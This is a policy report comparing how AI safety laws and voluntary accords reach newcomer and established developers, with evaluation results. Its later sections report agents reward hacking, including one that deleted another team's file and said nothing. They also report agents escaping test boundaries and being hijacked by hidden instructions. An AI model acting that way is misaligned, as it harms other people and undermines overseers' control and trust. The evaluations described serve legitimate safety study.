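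A voluntary code of practice describes how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act. In 2025 the established developers signed it, as did Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the Act and has to show its compliance in some other way.

China's measures have no threshold for computing power or revenue. A chatbot that could influence public opinion needs a security assessment before its launch, however small the company, so a Chinese start-up faces a check that an American one does not. But the assessment deals mostly with content, including political content, and much less with catastrophic risks. This may change, as China's economic planning agency said in November 2026 that it would set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, ifeng reported in *China fits AI with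 a 'safety valve'*.

The Gulf states have mostly relied on voluntary principles. In 2025, Saudi Arabia's communications regulator proposed a law that would let foreign governments apply their own rules to some data centres in the kingdom. The tightest constraint on Gulf developers probably comes from the United States. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department allowed Humain and Abu Dhabi's G42 to buy up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each, subject to security and reporting conditions.

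### A federal rulebook that newcomers cannot read

An executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which American developers give the federal government access to models before release. Officials discussed it on August 4 with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, and had no plan to publish it, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). Smaller labs were unhappy that the framework was kept private (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, 2026). In September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked President Trump to release the text (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

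A newcomer that was not at the meeting can't easily find out which models the framework covers or what a review involves. The government can also press a company that declines. CSIS reports that on June 12 it used export controls to block non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. A federal testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has separate agreements to test models from Microsoft, xAI and the three established developers. American newcomers without such agreements could presumably get similar ones if they asked, but DeepSeek and Moonshot probably could not.

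### A start-up with billions and no revenue

Suppose a start-up in San Francisco raises $3 billion from investors, none of whom controls it. It has no revenue, and in March 2027 it begins a training run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations.

1. **March 2027.** The start-up becomes a frontier developer in California as soon as training begins. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and it may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff who report serious dangers.
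2. **September 2027.** It releases the model and must publish a short transparency report giving the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, along with a way to contact the company. The report does not have to mention catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois now require incident reports too, within 72 hours.
3. **2028.** Revenue reaches $600 million, but nothing changes yet, because the revenue test looks at the previous calendar year.
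4. **January 1, 2029.** The start-up becomes a large frontier developer. It must publish and follow a safety framework, summarise its risk assessments whenever it releases a new model, and regularly send the states a summary of the risks from models it uses internally.
5. **April 1, 2029.** Illinois's audit duty begins, 90 days after the company first qualified.

The start-up could therefore train a frontier model and sell it for 16 months without a safety framework. If it offered the model in the EU, it would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model's training would pass 10²⁵ operations. Whatever its revenue, it would then have to test the model for systemic risks and reduce them.

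Even the few duties that apply early are hard to enforce. California's fines, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large frontier developers. New York and Illinois also restrict their fines to large frontier developers, Illinois through *Public Act 104-0538*, the enacted version of SB 315. If the start-up hid an incident in 2027, none of the three states could fine it under these acts, though a safety employee it punished for speaking up could sue in California.

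A start-up that followed Safe Superintelligence's plan to build superintelligence before selling anything would have even fewer duties. California requires the short transparency report only when a developer makes its model available to others, and only large developers have to report on internal use. But a company that uses a powerful model to automate its own research may be creating the danger that safety frameworks are meant to address.

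A developer's source of funding also affects which rules apply to it. The laws add up the revenue of all companies under common control, so a start-up whose founder controls a large business is treated as having that business's revenue. A start-up founded by someone like Elon Musk could therefore have the full set of duties from its first day of training, while an equally rich one with many small investors would not have them until it earned enough revenue from customers. New York and Illinois define a developer as a nongovernmental person or organisation, which probably excludes a public research body such as Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. It is less clear whether the definition excludes a state-owned company such as Humain.

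New York's first version of the RAISE Act would have applied to the start-up much earlier. According to JD Supra, it defined a large developer as one that had spent over $100 million on computing power for frontier models, and it covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million to train. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains that a 2026 amendment replaced the spending test with California's revenue test. The amendment also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

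California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. They also required the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definition of a large frontier developer so that it applies to "well-resourced" developers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) likewise treats which companies to cover as a choice California still has to make.

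### Capable models below the threshold

A developer can also escape the state laws by training efficiently. Mistral Large 4 took roughly 5.8 million chip-hours, on chips about 2.5 times as powerful as an H100, which can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips rarely reach their peak speed in training. At 40% of it, the total is

5.8 million × 3,600 seconds × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

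That is twice the EU's threshold but a fifth of the American threshold of 10²⁶. Calculating at lower precision could double the figure, and later reinforcement learning would add more, but the model probably still falls below the American threshold. If so, Mistral has no duties for it under any of the three state laws, even though American companies can download it.

DeepSeek's V3 fell below both thresholds. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token of training data. With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, V3's training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold.

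Exempting models that trail the leaders makes sense if the law is meant only for new and poorly understood dangers. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous regardless of how good other models are. The best newcomers are roughly half a year behind, so they are now reaching the capability levels at which established developers had to decide on safeguards in the spring.

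Distillation widens the gap because the state laws count the operations that a developer itself uses, including later fine-tuning, but not those that another company used to train the teacher model. As budgets grow, though, more newcomers will cross the threshold. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 models above 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, compared with a handful today.

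### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should cover large developers rather than particular models. Their example is o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that beat many frontier models at programming but almost certainly took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Models like this also give better answers when they have more time to work on a question, which a count of training operations does not measure.

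Training operations are also becoming harder to count. A developer may use one model to write training data for another, restart a failed run, or let a model keep learning after release. Each state could treat these cases differently, and a developer near the threshold could choose a counting method that keeps it below. If a law applied to models with dangerous capabilities instead, developers would have a reason not to look for those capabilities.

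Some dangers come from how a company operates rather than from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or combine several modest models into a dangerous system. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, whose products can suddenly become risky if the bank's procedures fail, so regulators supervise the whole bank. A medicine changes much less after it leaves the factory, so regulators can concentrate on the product.

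Ball and Ramakrishnan draft an illustrative trigger that would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. If the start-up with no revenue planned to spend $1.2 billion of its $3 billion on this work in 2027, the law would cover it that year, two years before SB 53's main duties would.

A developer might try to stay below the limit by splitting its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that this would be easy to spot in an industry with so few firms, and that courts and regulators have dealt with similar schemes in banking, bankruptcy and labour law.

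A rule that applies only to developers spending at least $1 billion a year is less likely to cover small, skilled ones. Mistral, whose final training run was worth about $23 million, could be spending well below that threshold. The cost of reaching a given capability also keeps falling. If it fell by two-thirds each year, a model that cost $1 billion in 2027 would cost about $110 million in 2029 and $37 million in 2030. By then dozens of companies could build it while spending far less than $1 billion a year.

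Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this and admit they have no very good answer for risky models behind the frontier. If only a few companies could build such models, a second set of rules might cover them. Otherwise, they favour investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, since strict limits on who may own a powerful model would threaten personal liberty. They still think the leading companies need their own rules, because new kinds of danger are likely to appear there first.

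A law could combine the approaches by using a spending trigger to decide which companies to supervise as a whole and a capability test for anyone who releases a model. Legislators could also borrow from other industries, for example by requiring insurance or by having regulators audit new entrants early, as US regulators do with trucking firms.

### Has anyone moved to avoid the rules?

Regulatory arbitrage means choosing a location, size or legal form to face weaker rules. In the clearest AI case, Meta said in July 2024 that it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because regulation there was too unpredictable. Its licences for Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 then barred people and companies based in the EU from using the multimodal models. But Meta's main dispute was over whether privacy law let it train on Europeans' posts, so the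 case is weak evidence about safety rules.

Manus, which makes AI agents, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025 after American investors put money into it. The move made it easier to deal with US limits on investment and technology. Manus relied on other developers' models.

A company can threaten to leave a market more easily than it can actually leave, and it can easily withdraw the threat. In May 2023, Sam Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act. Two days later, he wrote that the company had no plans to leave.

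A developer would gain little under the current laws by moving its headquarters. Crowell & Moring note that the three state laws cover any developer whose models people in those states can use. A company that left San Francisco for Texas would keep all its duties unless it also stopped serving customers in California.

Developers can more easily avoid the rules through size or legal form. A developer could stop a training run at 9 × 10²⁵ operations, use its best model only internally, or keep its revenue low by giving the model away. None of these would break SB 53, and companies also do all three for ordinary reasons, so it is hard to prove that a developer is trying to avoid the rules.

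### Open weights and borders

Suppose a Chinese company with $1 billion in revenue publishes the weights of a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train. The company would qualify as a large frontier developer under SB 53, so California could sue it for failing to publish a safety framework. But the state would have trouble collecting a fine if the company had no staff or property in the United States.

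An American cloud company could download the weights and sell access to the model. SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose duties only on developers, as CSIS points out, so the cloud company would have none. A customer who trained away the model's refusals would have none either, because that takes far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Only the original developer would have legal duties, and California can't easily enforce them against it.

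Governments have much more power over closed models than over open-weight ones. The United States restricted Mythos and Fable in June with an order to a single company. A similar order to the publisher of an open-weight model would not affect copies people had already downloaded. Meta's European exclusion had the same weakness, since a licence that forbids downloads can't remove the copies people already have.

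Few people can run a trillion-parameter model at home. Most users rely on one of a small number of hosting companies, so a law could give duties to hosts as well as to developers. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have placed obligations on companies that supply computing power. Duties on hosts could control large-scale commercial use fairly well, but not use by a criminal group or a government with its own servers.

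### The White House accord and the Paris Call

Voluntary agreements can include companies that the law leaves out, if those companies choose to join. The six signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of September 29, 2026, are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. Gan describes its four layers: internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, a team that makes sure those controls work, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) stresses that all of this is voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the deal as companies policing themselves.

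Two major newcomers, Meta and xAI, signed the Trump AI accord. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) describes reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, drafted it. Amazon and Microsoft attended the ceremony but did not sign. No Chinese or European developer is a party to the accord.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on November 9. Six countries and ten companies signed it, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, The Next Web reported that month in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both agreements, Google and Meta only the American one,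 and Microsoft only the French one.

Gan argues that the accord would not slow a race, because audits don't change developers' reasons for speeding up. Audits could still make developers do more safety work, so Gan tests the effect of requiring every developer to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%. Three racing developers respond by raising the share they spend on research from 50% to 75%, the most the rule allows. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. Combining the same safety requirement with a common limit on speed would lower it to 4%.

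Gan finds a similar response when safety research becomes more productive. Developers race faster because they feel safer, which cancels between a quarter and a third of the benefit in most of the cases he calculates. A drop of 21 percentage points would still be a large gain, so the model does not show that audits are useless. It also leaves out how well the auditors do their job, which is hard for outsiders to judge because the accord doesn't require anyone to publish the results.

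### Slowing down by agreement

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, with support from the heads of other established developers: Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

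On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise it only when developers can show adequate safeguards (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

A newcomer that stayed out could undermine either plan. Under Amodei's plan, if the newcomer started 180 days behind and each wait delayed the leaders' next model by its full length, two waits of 90 days or three of 60 would use up the leaders' lead. Under OpenAI's plan, the newcomer's absence would matter little until the newcomer reached the agreed limit. If the leaders were still waiting at that limit half a year after reaching it, the newcomer would catch up and could then continue past it alone.

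Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much one developer outside the common rule raises the risk. The probability of catastrophe is 6% if all three developers follow the rule, about 39% if two follow it while the third keeps half its computing power on research, and 75% in an open race. The 39% is well below 75% because two of the three developers have become much safer. The outsider might also slow down a little once it was well ahead. The calculation assumes that the outsider has as much computing power as the others, which is currently true of SpaceX and perhaps Amazon or Meta, but not of any Chinese developer.

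A less ambitious rule would also help. In Gan's main scenario, the best common rule that delays the end of the takeoff by at most a year lowers the probability from 75% to 47%.

A law such as Amodei's would bind American newcomers unless Congress copied the states' revenue test, which would exempt the start-up with $3 billion until 2029. Chinese developers would be outside the law either way. Their shortage of chips gives the leaders some room to wait, and the Chinese developers that depend on distillation would slow down somewhat along with the models they copy. Both advantages would shrink if the United States sold China more chips.

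Whether a capability limit reaches newcomers also depends on how capability is measured. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objected that perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also objected that a limit on it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. A quick gain from reinforcement learning, like the one Mistral made, might barely change perplexity, so a newcomer could stay within the limit while becoming much more capable.

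### Do the rules protect the leaders?

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Several facts about AI fit this theory. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks, so the law mostly required them to do what they already did. The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported Illinois's SB 315. CSIS finds that the most burdensome proposals failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. The companies that met at the White House in August know what is in the federal framework, unlike their smaller competitors.

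Some policy experts have also joined the leading companies. Ball joined OpenAI after arguing for entity-based rules, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped write *Trust but Verify*, is now at Anthropic. Nothing suggests that either acted improperly, but experts who may later work for these companies could come to share the companies' view of what is reasonable.

Compliance has a large fixed cost, so it burdens small companies most. If audits, lawyers and reports cost $10 million a year, a developer with revenue of $20 billion spends 0.05% of it on them, while one with $50 million spends 20%. Pacing rules might favor the leading companies even more, because a limit that they have already reached and nobody else may pass would keep a newcomer with a better idea from overtaking them. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI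 leaders beg*, December 2026). Gan adds that the White House accord's signatories will meet regularly to set standards, which may raise antitrust concerns.

If demanding licences keep out new developers, the public would lose some safety as well as lower prices. Such a licence might have stopped Anthropic from starting in 2021, and it could stop the next cautious founder. With fewer developers, a few executives would also hold enormous power, and governments would hear fewer independent views of what is dangerous.

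The worked example above best answers the concern about compliance costs. The state laws require a start-up with little revenue to write a short report, make honest statements, protect whistleblowers and give notice of serious incidents. The expensive duties fall on companies with at least $500 million in revenue, so if the laws favour anyone, they favour well-funded newcomers. Ball and Ramakrishnan similarly expect a high spending threshold to reduce the pressure towards market concentration.

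A company's support for a rule does not prove that the rule is bad. A careful developer has an honest reason to want its rivals to be careful too, though it can also want an advantage over them. Illinois's audits will cost OpenAI and Anthropic money that a small start-up will not have to spend. The industry is also divided. Much of it fought SB 1047, and Meta, which reportedly supplied the text of the White House accord, is trying to catch up.

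These replies work less well for pacing rules and the federal framework. Any pacing rule affects who leads. The government could reduce this effect by applying the limit to dangerous capabilities, letting anyone who met the safety standard continue, and not letting the leading companies make the decision. The secrecy of the federal framework is harder to defend, because a newcomer can't prepare for a review whose terms it hasn't seen.

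## How the safety records of new and established AI developers compare

Many new developers have few legal duties, so their safety depends largely on what they choose to do. The broadest comparison of those choices is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to June 3 and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew best. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores, on a scale where an A is 4 and an F is 0.

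| Developer | Home | Founded | Overall score | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2021 | 2.66 | B− | B− | B+ |
| OpenAI | US | 2015 | 2.28 | C+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | UK and US | 2010 | 2.01 | C | C | B− |
| Meta (AI laboratory) | US | 2013 | 1.32 | C− | D− | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | 2019 | 0.88 | D− | C− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 2009 | 0.87 | D− | C− | D |
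| xAI | US | 2023 | 0.65 | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | China | 2023 | 0.47 | F | D− | D− |
| Mistral | France | 2023 | 0.33 | F | F | D− |

The three established developers average 2.32, and the six newcomers average 0.75. Google DeepMind, the lowest-scoring established developer, is still well ahead of Meta, the highest-scoring newcomer. But even the established developers scored no higher than a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI more capable than people. The reviewers also criticised all three, along with Meta, for weakening their promises to pause.

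The newcomers as a group are not catching up. Since the previous edition in winter 2025, Meta has risen from D to D+, while Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek have fallen. OpenAI has also fallen slightly. Some of the decline may come from two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use.

### Secrecy and bad practice

The index partly measures how much companies disclose. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, and the four on safety frameworks assess published documents. A company that tested its models thoroughly but told nobody could get the same F for risk assessment as one that tested nothing. The institute acknowledges that it can't always separate poor transparency from poor practice, and it has to take companies' official reports as truthful.

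The five companies that answered the survey (Meta, Z.ai and the three established developers) hold the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering can also raise a company's score, because it is one of the indicators and gives reviewers more information about the company's safety practices. Some newcomers may also disclose more to governments than to the public. Chinese companies file security assessments with their regulators, and the European code of practice that Mistral signed does not always require a developer to publish the safety framework it sends to officials.

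Grades for current harms depend less on disclosure, because the reviewers could use benchmark results and publicly reported incidents. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a C− in this category, one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind. On average, the newcomers scored about 1.4 points lower than the established developers, compared with almost 2 points lower for information sharing. Secrecy therefore seems to explain some, but not most, of the newcomers' low scores.

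The institute also organised an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely, and one of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed that statement. Outside reviewers decide the grades, but the institute chose the reviewers and the indicators. It also keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers can't see how far the reviewers disagreed.

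### Possible reasons for the gap

A developer's age alone probably doesn't explain its score. The three failing companies were all founded in 2023, but Alibaba Cloud, the oldest of the nine, scores 0.87. Anthropic was only two years old when it published the first responsible scaling policy, so a young company can write a safety policy if it wants one.

Wealth explains the differences in score even less. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). That is a tiny fraction of Alibaba's revenue, yet the two companies have almost the same score. xAI failed although its parent company owns the largest AI data centre in the world.

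Capability fits the scores better, since the three companies with the best models also have the three best grades. A developer whose models can't yet do much damage has less reason to test for dangerous abilities or to restrict access. It may also have fewer staff to spare while it tries to catch up. However, Anthropic wrote its 2023 policy when OpenAI was the clear market leader, so a developer can take precautions without leading the market.

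Leaders' beliefs probably matter too. The reviewers considered Mistral the most dismissive of frontier risks, and it came last. Meta rose from sixth to fourth after a change of leadership, and reviewers noticed that it had started to take these risks more seriously. But xAI got an F even though Elon Musk has warned about AI for more than a decade and supported California's SB 1047. One reviewer noted the gap between Musk's statements and the company's actions.

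Home-country regulation is the weakest explanation, because the three failing grades come from the United States, China and Europe. The American companies' scores differ by as much as two points, about twice the difference between the American and Chinese averages. Chinese law seems to help a little, since the reviewers attributed Z.ai's and Alibaba's ratings largely to regulation rather than to the companies' own initiative, but DeepSeek scored lower under the same regulators. SB 53 had been in force for only five months when the institute stopped collecting evidence, so the index can't show much about its effects.

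Nine companies are too few to separate these explanations statistically. The pattern suggests, but only tentatively, that leaders' priorities and a model's capability matter more than a company's age or wealth.

### How often agents cheat

A company's policies may not predict how its models behave. In December 2026, the AI security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It includes a test of reward hacking, in which an AI agent takes a forbidden or harmful shortcut to complete a task. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

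OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 4.1%. The two companies' models took the top seven of 20 places. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs, and open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were also among the worst, as InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports.

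Apart from Google's, these results fit a simple division between established developers and newcomers. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash came last, cheating in 62.8% of runs, while Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. That difference is larger than the one between Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Google DeepMind has one safety framework for both of its models, so the details of how it trained each one must matter a great deal. Flash is Google's faster, cheaper line, and a company's cheapest model may be the one that most customers use.

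Even the best performers cheat more often in other settings. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a study of hacking tests it ran on five OpenAI and Anthropic models. The agents had to find a hidden string of characters without leaving the permitted systems or breaking other rules. Some searched the internet for answers or attacked computers outside the task.

*最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports cheating rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475 runs) for GPT-5.4. UK AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the AI monitor that looked for cheating may have missed some cases. When a configuration error made a task impossible, one model kept trying and wrote code to reach internet services outside the institute, which set off a security alert. The study included no new developers, so it can't show whether they would have done worse.

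### Government tests of Chinese models

In September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow the hidden instructions as agents built on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

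CAISI is not neutral in the competition with China. President Trump's AI Action Plan requires it to evaluate Chinese models, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the results to argue against relying on foreign AI. Its later reports were more favourable to Chinese developers in some respects, which makes it less likely that the findings were politically driven.

| Model | Published | Capability | Safeguards |
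|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Behind the best US model on almost every benchmark | Very weak against jailbreaks and hijacking |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1 | Not part of the evaluation |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About eight months behind the frontier | Not part of the evaluation |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Similar to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier | Mixed |
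| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Significantly below the frontier in hacking | Did not stop offensive hacking |

GLM-5.2 is the most useful case for comparing safeguards. CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks on it, and none succeeded. It resisted an automated system that kept generating new attacks for longer than other open-weight models did, but not for as long as closed American models. It also refused most of the 30 plainly malicious requests about hacking that CAISI wrote, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks.

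GLM-5.2 did much worse when the request did not sound malicious. CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a known flaw in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, with up to 300 turns for each. It never refused. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models.

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found a similar weakness in Moonshot's model, whose safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to build exploits or carry out offensive operations. Mistral found that Kimi K3 refuses 94% of malicious hacking requests. Both findings can be true, because a model can refuse to answer a question from someone who admits to criminal intent and still carry out the same attack when the prompt presents it as a technical exercise.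 A refusal rate for single questions is therefore weak evidence of how a model behaves as an agent.

The comparisons also treat open and closed models differently. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 and the DeepSeek models on its own servers from the published weights, but it tested the American models' safeguards with their companies' external filters on, as ordinary customers would encounter them. This is a reasonable way to compare what a criminal could obtain, because anyone can download the Chinese models without filters. It is a less fair test of how carefully Z.ai or DeepSeek runs its own service, which may have protections that the weights lack.

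The American models named in these safeguard tests come from OpenAI and Anthropic. CAISI's results therefore can't show whether DeepSeek's weaknesses come from the company being Chinese, being new or publishing its models' weights. Similar tests of Grok and Mistral's models would help separate these explanations.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

In August 2026, Z.ai faced a decision similar to one Anthropic had faced in April. Anthropic had found that Claude Mythos Preview could build complete cyberattacks by itself, and gave access only to selected defenders. In June, Anthropic released a successor with safeguards to the public.

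Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on August 14, Z.ai announced it would hold back the weights of its new GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its protections, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The reporters Baptista and Chen wrote that selected partners would get access first, and that Z.ai planned to limit the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying weights.

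One newcomer adopted part of an established developer's practice when its model became capable enough to need it. This supports the idea that some newcomers score low on safety partly because their models have been less dangerous.

Z.ai's temporary limits lasted two weeks, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic still require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. Z.ai then published the weights under a licence that allows almost any use. It had described three layers of protection: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training the model to refuse malicious tasks. Only the training carries over to a downloaded copy, and users can undo it.

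In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. None of these techniques worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, and has an interest in showing that open weights are dangerous, but the result fits CAISI's earlier findings on GLM-5.2. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that defenders can use GLM-5.3 too.

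CAISI judged in September that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for hacking. The security firm Irregular found that it completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model. In separate tests, Irregular found that it repeatedly ignored instructions (both results are in AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). Japan's AI safety institute found it more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing attack code (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026).

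### xAI's record

xAI has had more public safety failures than most newcomers, and it had plenty of money to prevent them. It published a draft risk-management framework in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months. The final version came out in August, six weeks after the company had released Grok 4 without a safety report.

Unlike most other developers' frameworks, xAI's set a numerical limit on bad behaviour. The company would release a model only if it gave dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. This limit was very lenient, and Grok 4.1 came close to breaking it, with a reported rate of 49%, up from 43% for Grok 4.

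The index's reviewers gave xAI some credit for its analysis of threats, but found that its framework named nobody with the authority to make safety decisions and did not connect its thresholds to release decisions. They saw no sign of a meaningful safety team. CNN reported in January 2026 that three people who worked on safety at xAI had recently left. For the first time, the company did not answer the institute's survey.

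| Date | What happened | xAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X | It blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions, published the instructions and promised constant monitoring |
| July 2025 | Grok praised Hitler and made antisemitic remarks | It apologised, blamed an update that had been live for 16 hours and removed the new instructions |
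| December 2025 to January 2026 | Users got Grok to undress women and children in photographs | It limited image generation on X to paying users, then blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing |

The last incident did the most harm. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Regulators in Britain, the EU and California opened investigations, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok.

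None of these failures could have caused a global catastrophe, but they show weaknesses in xAI's controls. In May, one person changed the instructions of Grok, a widely used chatbot, without approval. xAI promised stricter checks, but two months later another change to Grok's instructions caused a worse incident. The same weaknesses could let an unsafe change through in a much more capable system. In January, xAI first restricted the image tool to paying users, which reduced the number of people who could misuse it but did not remove the dangerous function.

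xAI looks somewhat worse than other developers because Grok posts its answers publicly on X, where millions can see its mistakes, while most chatbots make theirs in private. Grok's failures are also easier to attribute than a suicide that may have followed months of private conversations. OpenAI and Google both face lawsuits over deaths in which their chatbots allegedly played a part, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

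### Newcomers that published frameworks

The index leaves out many of the newcomers that have published safety policies. In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published safety policies, and nine of them are newcomers: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia and xAI.

Several of these companies published a safety framework long before their models were likely to need one. In 2024, Magic, an American start-up that builds programming assistants, promised to run a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities once its models passed 50% on a public programming benchmark. South Korea's Naver published a policy the same year that includes regular assessments of its most capable systems. Abu Dhabi's G42 followed in February 2025 with thresholds for biological and cyber risks, although no Emirati law required them.

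Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, focuses its framework on risks its customers already face, such as leaks of confidential data, and treats catastrophic scenarios as speculative. Counting frameworks would therefore give Cohere and G42 equal credit for quite different commitments.

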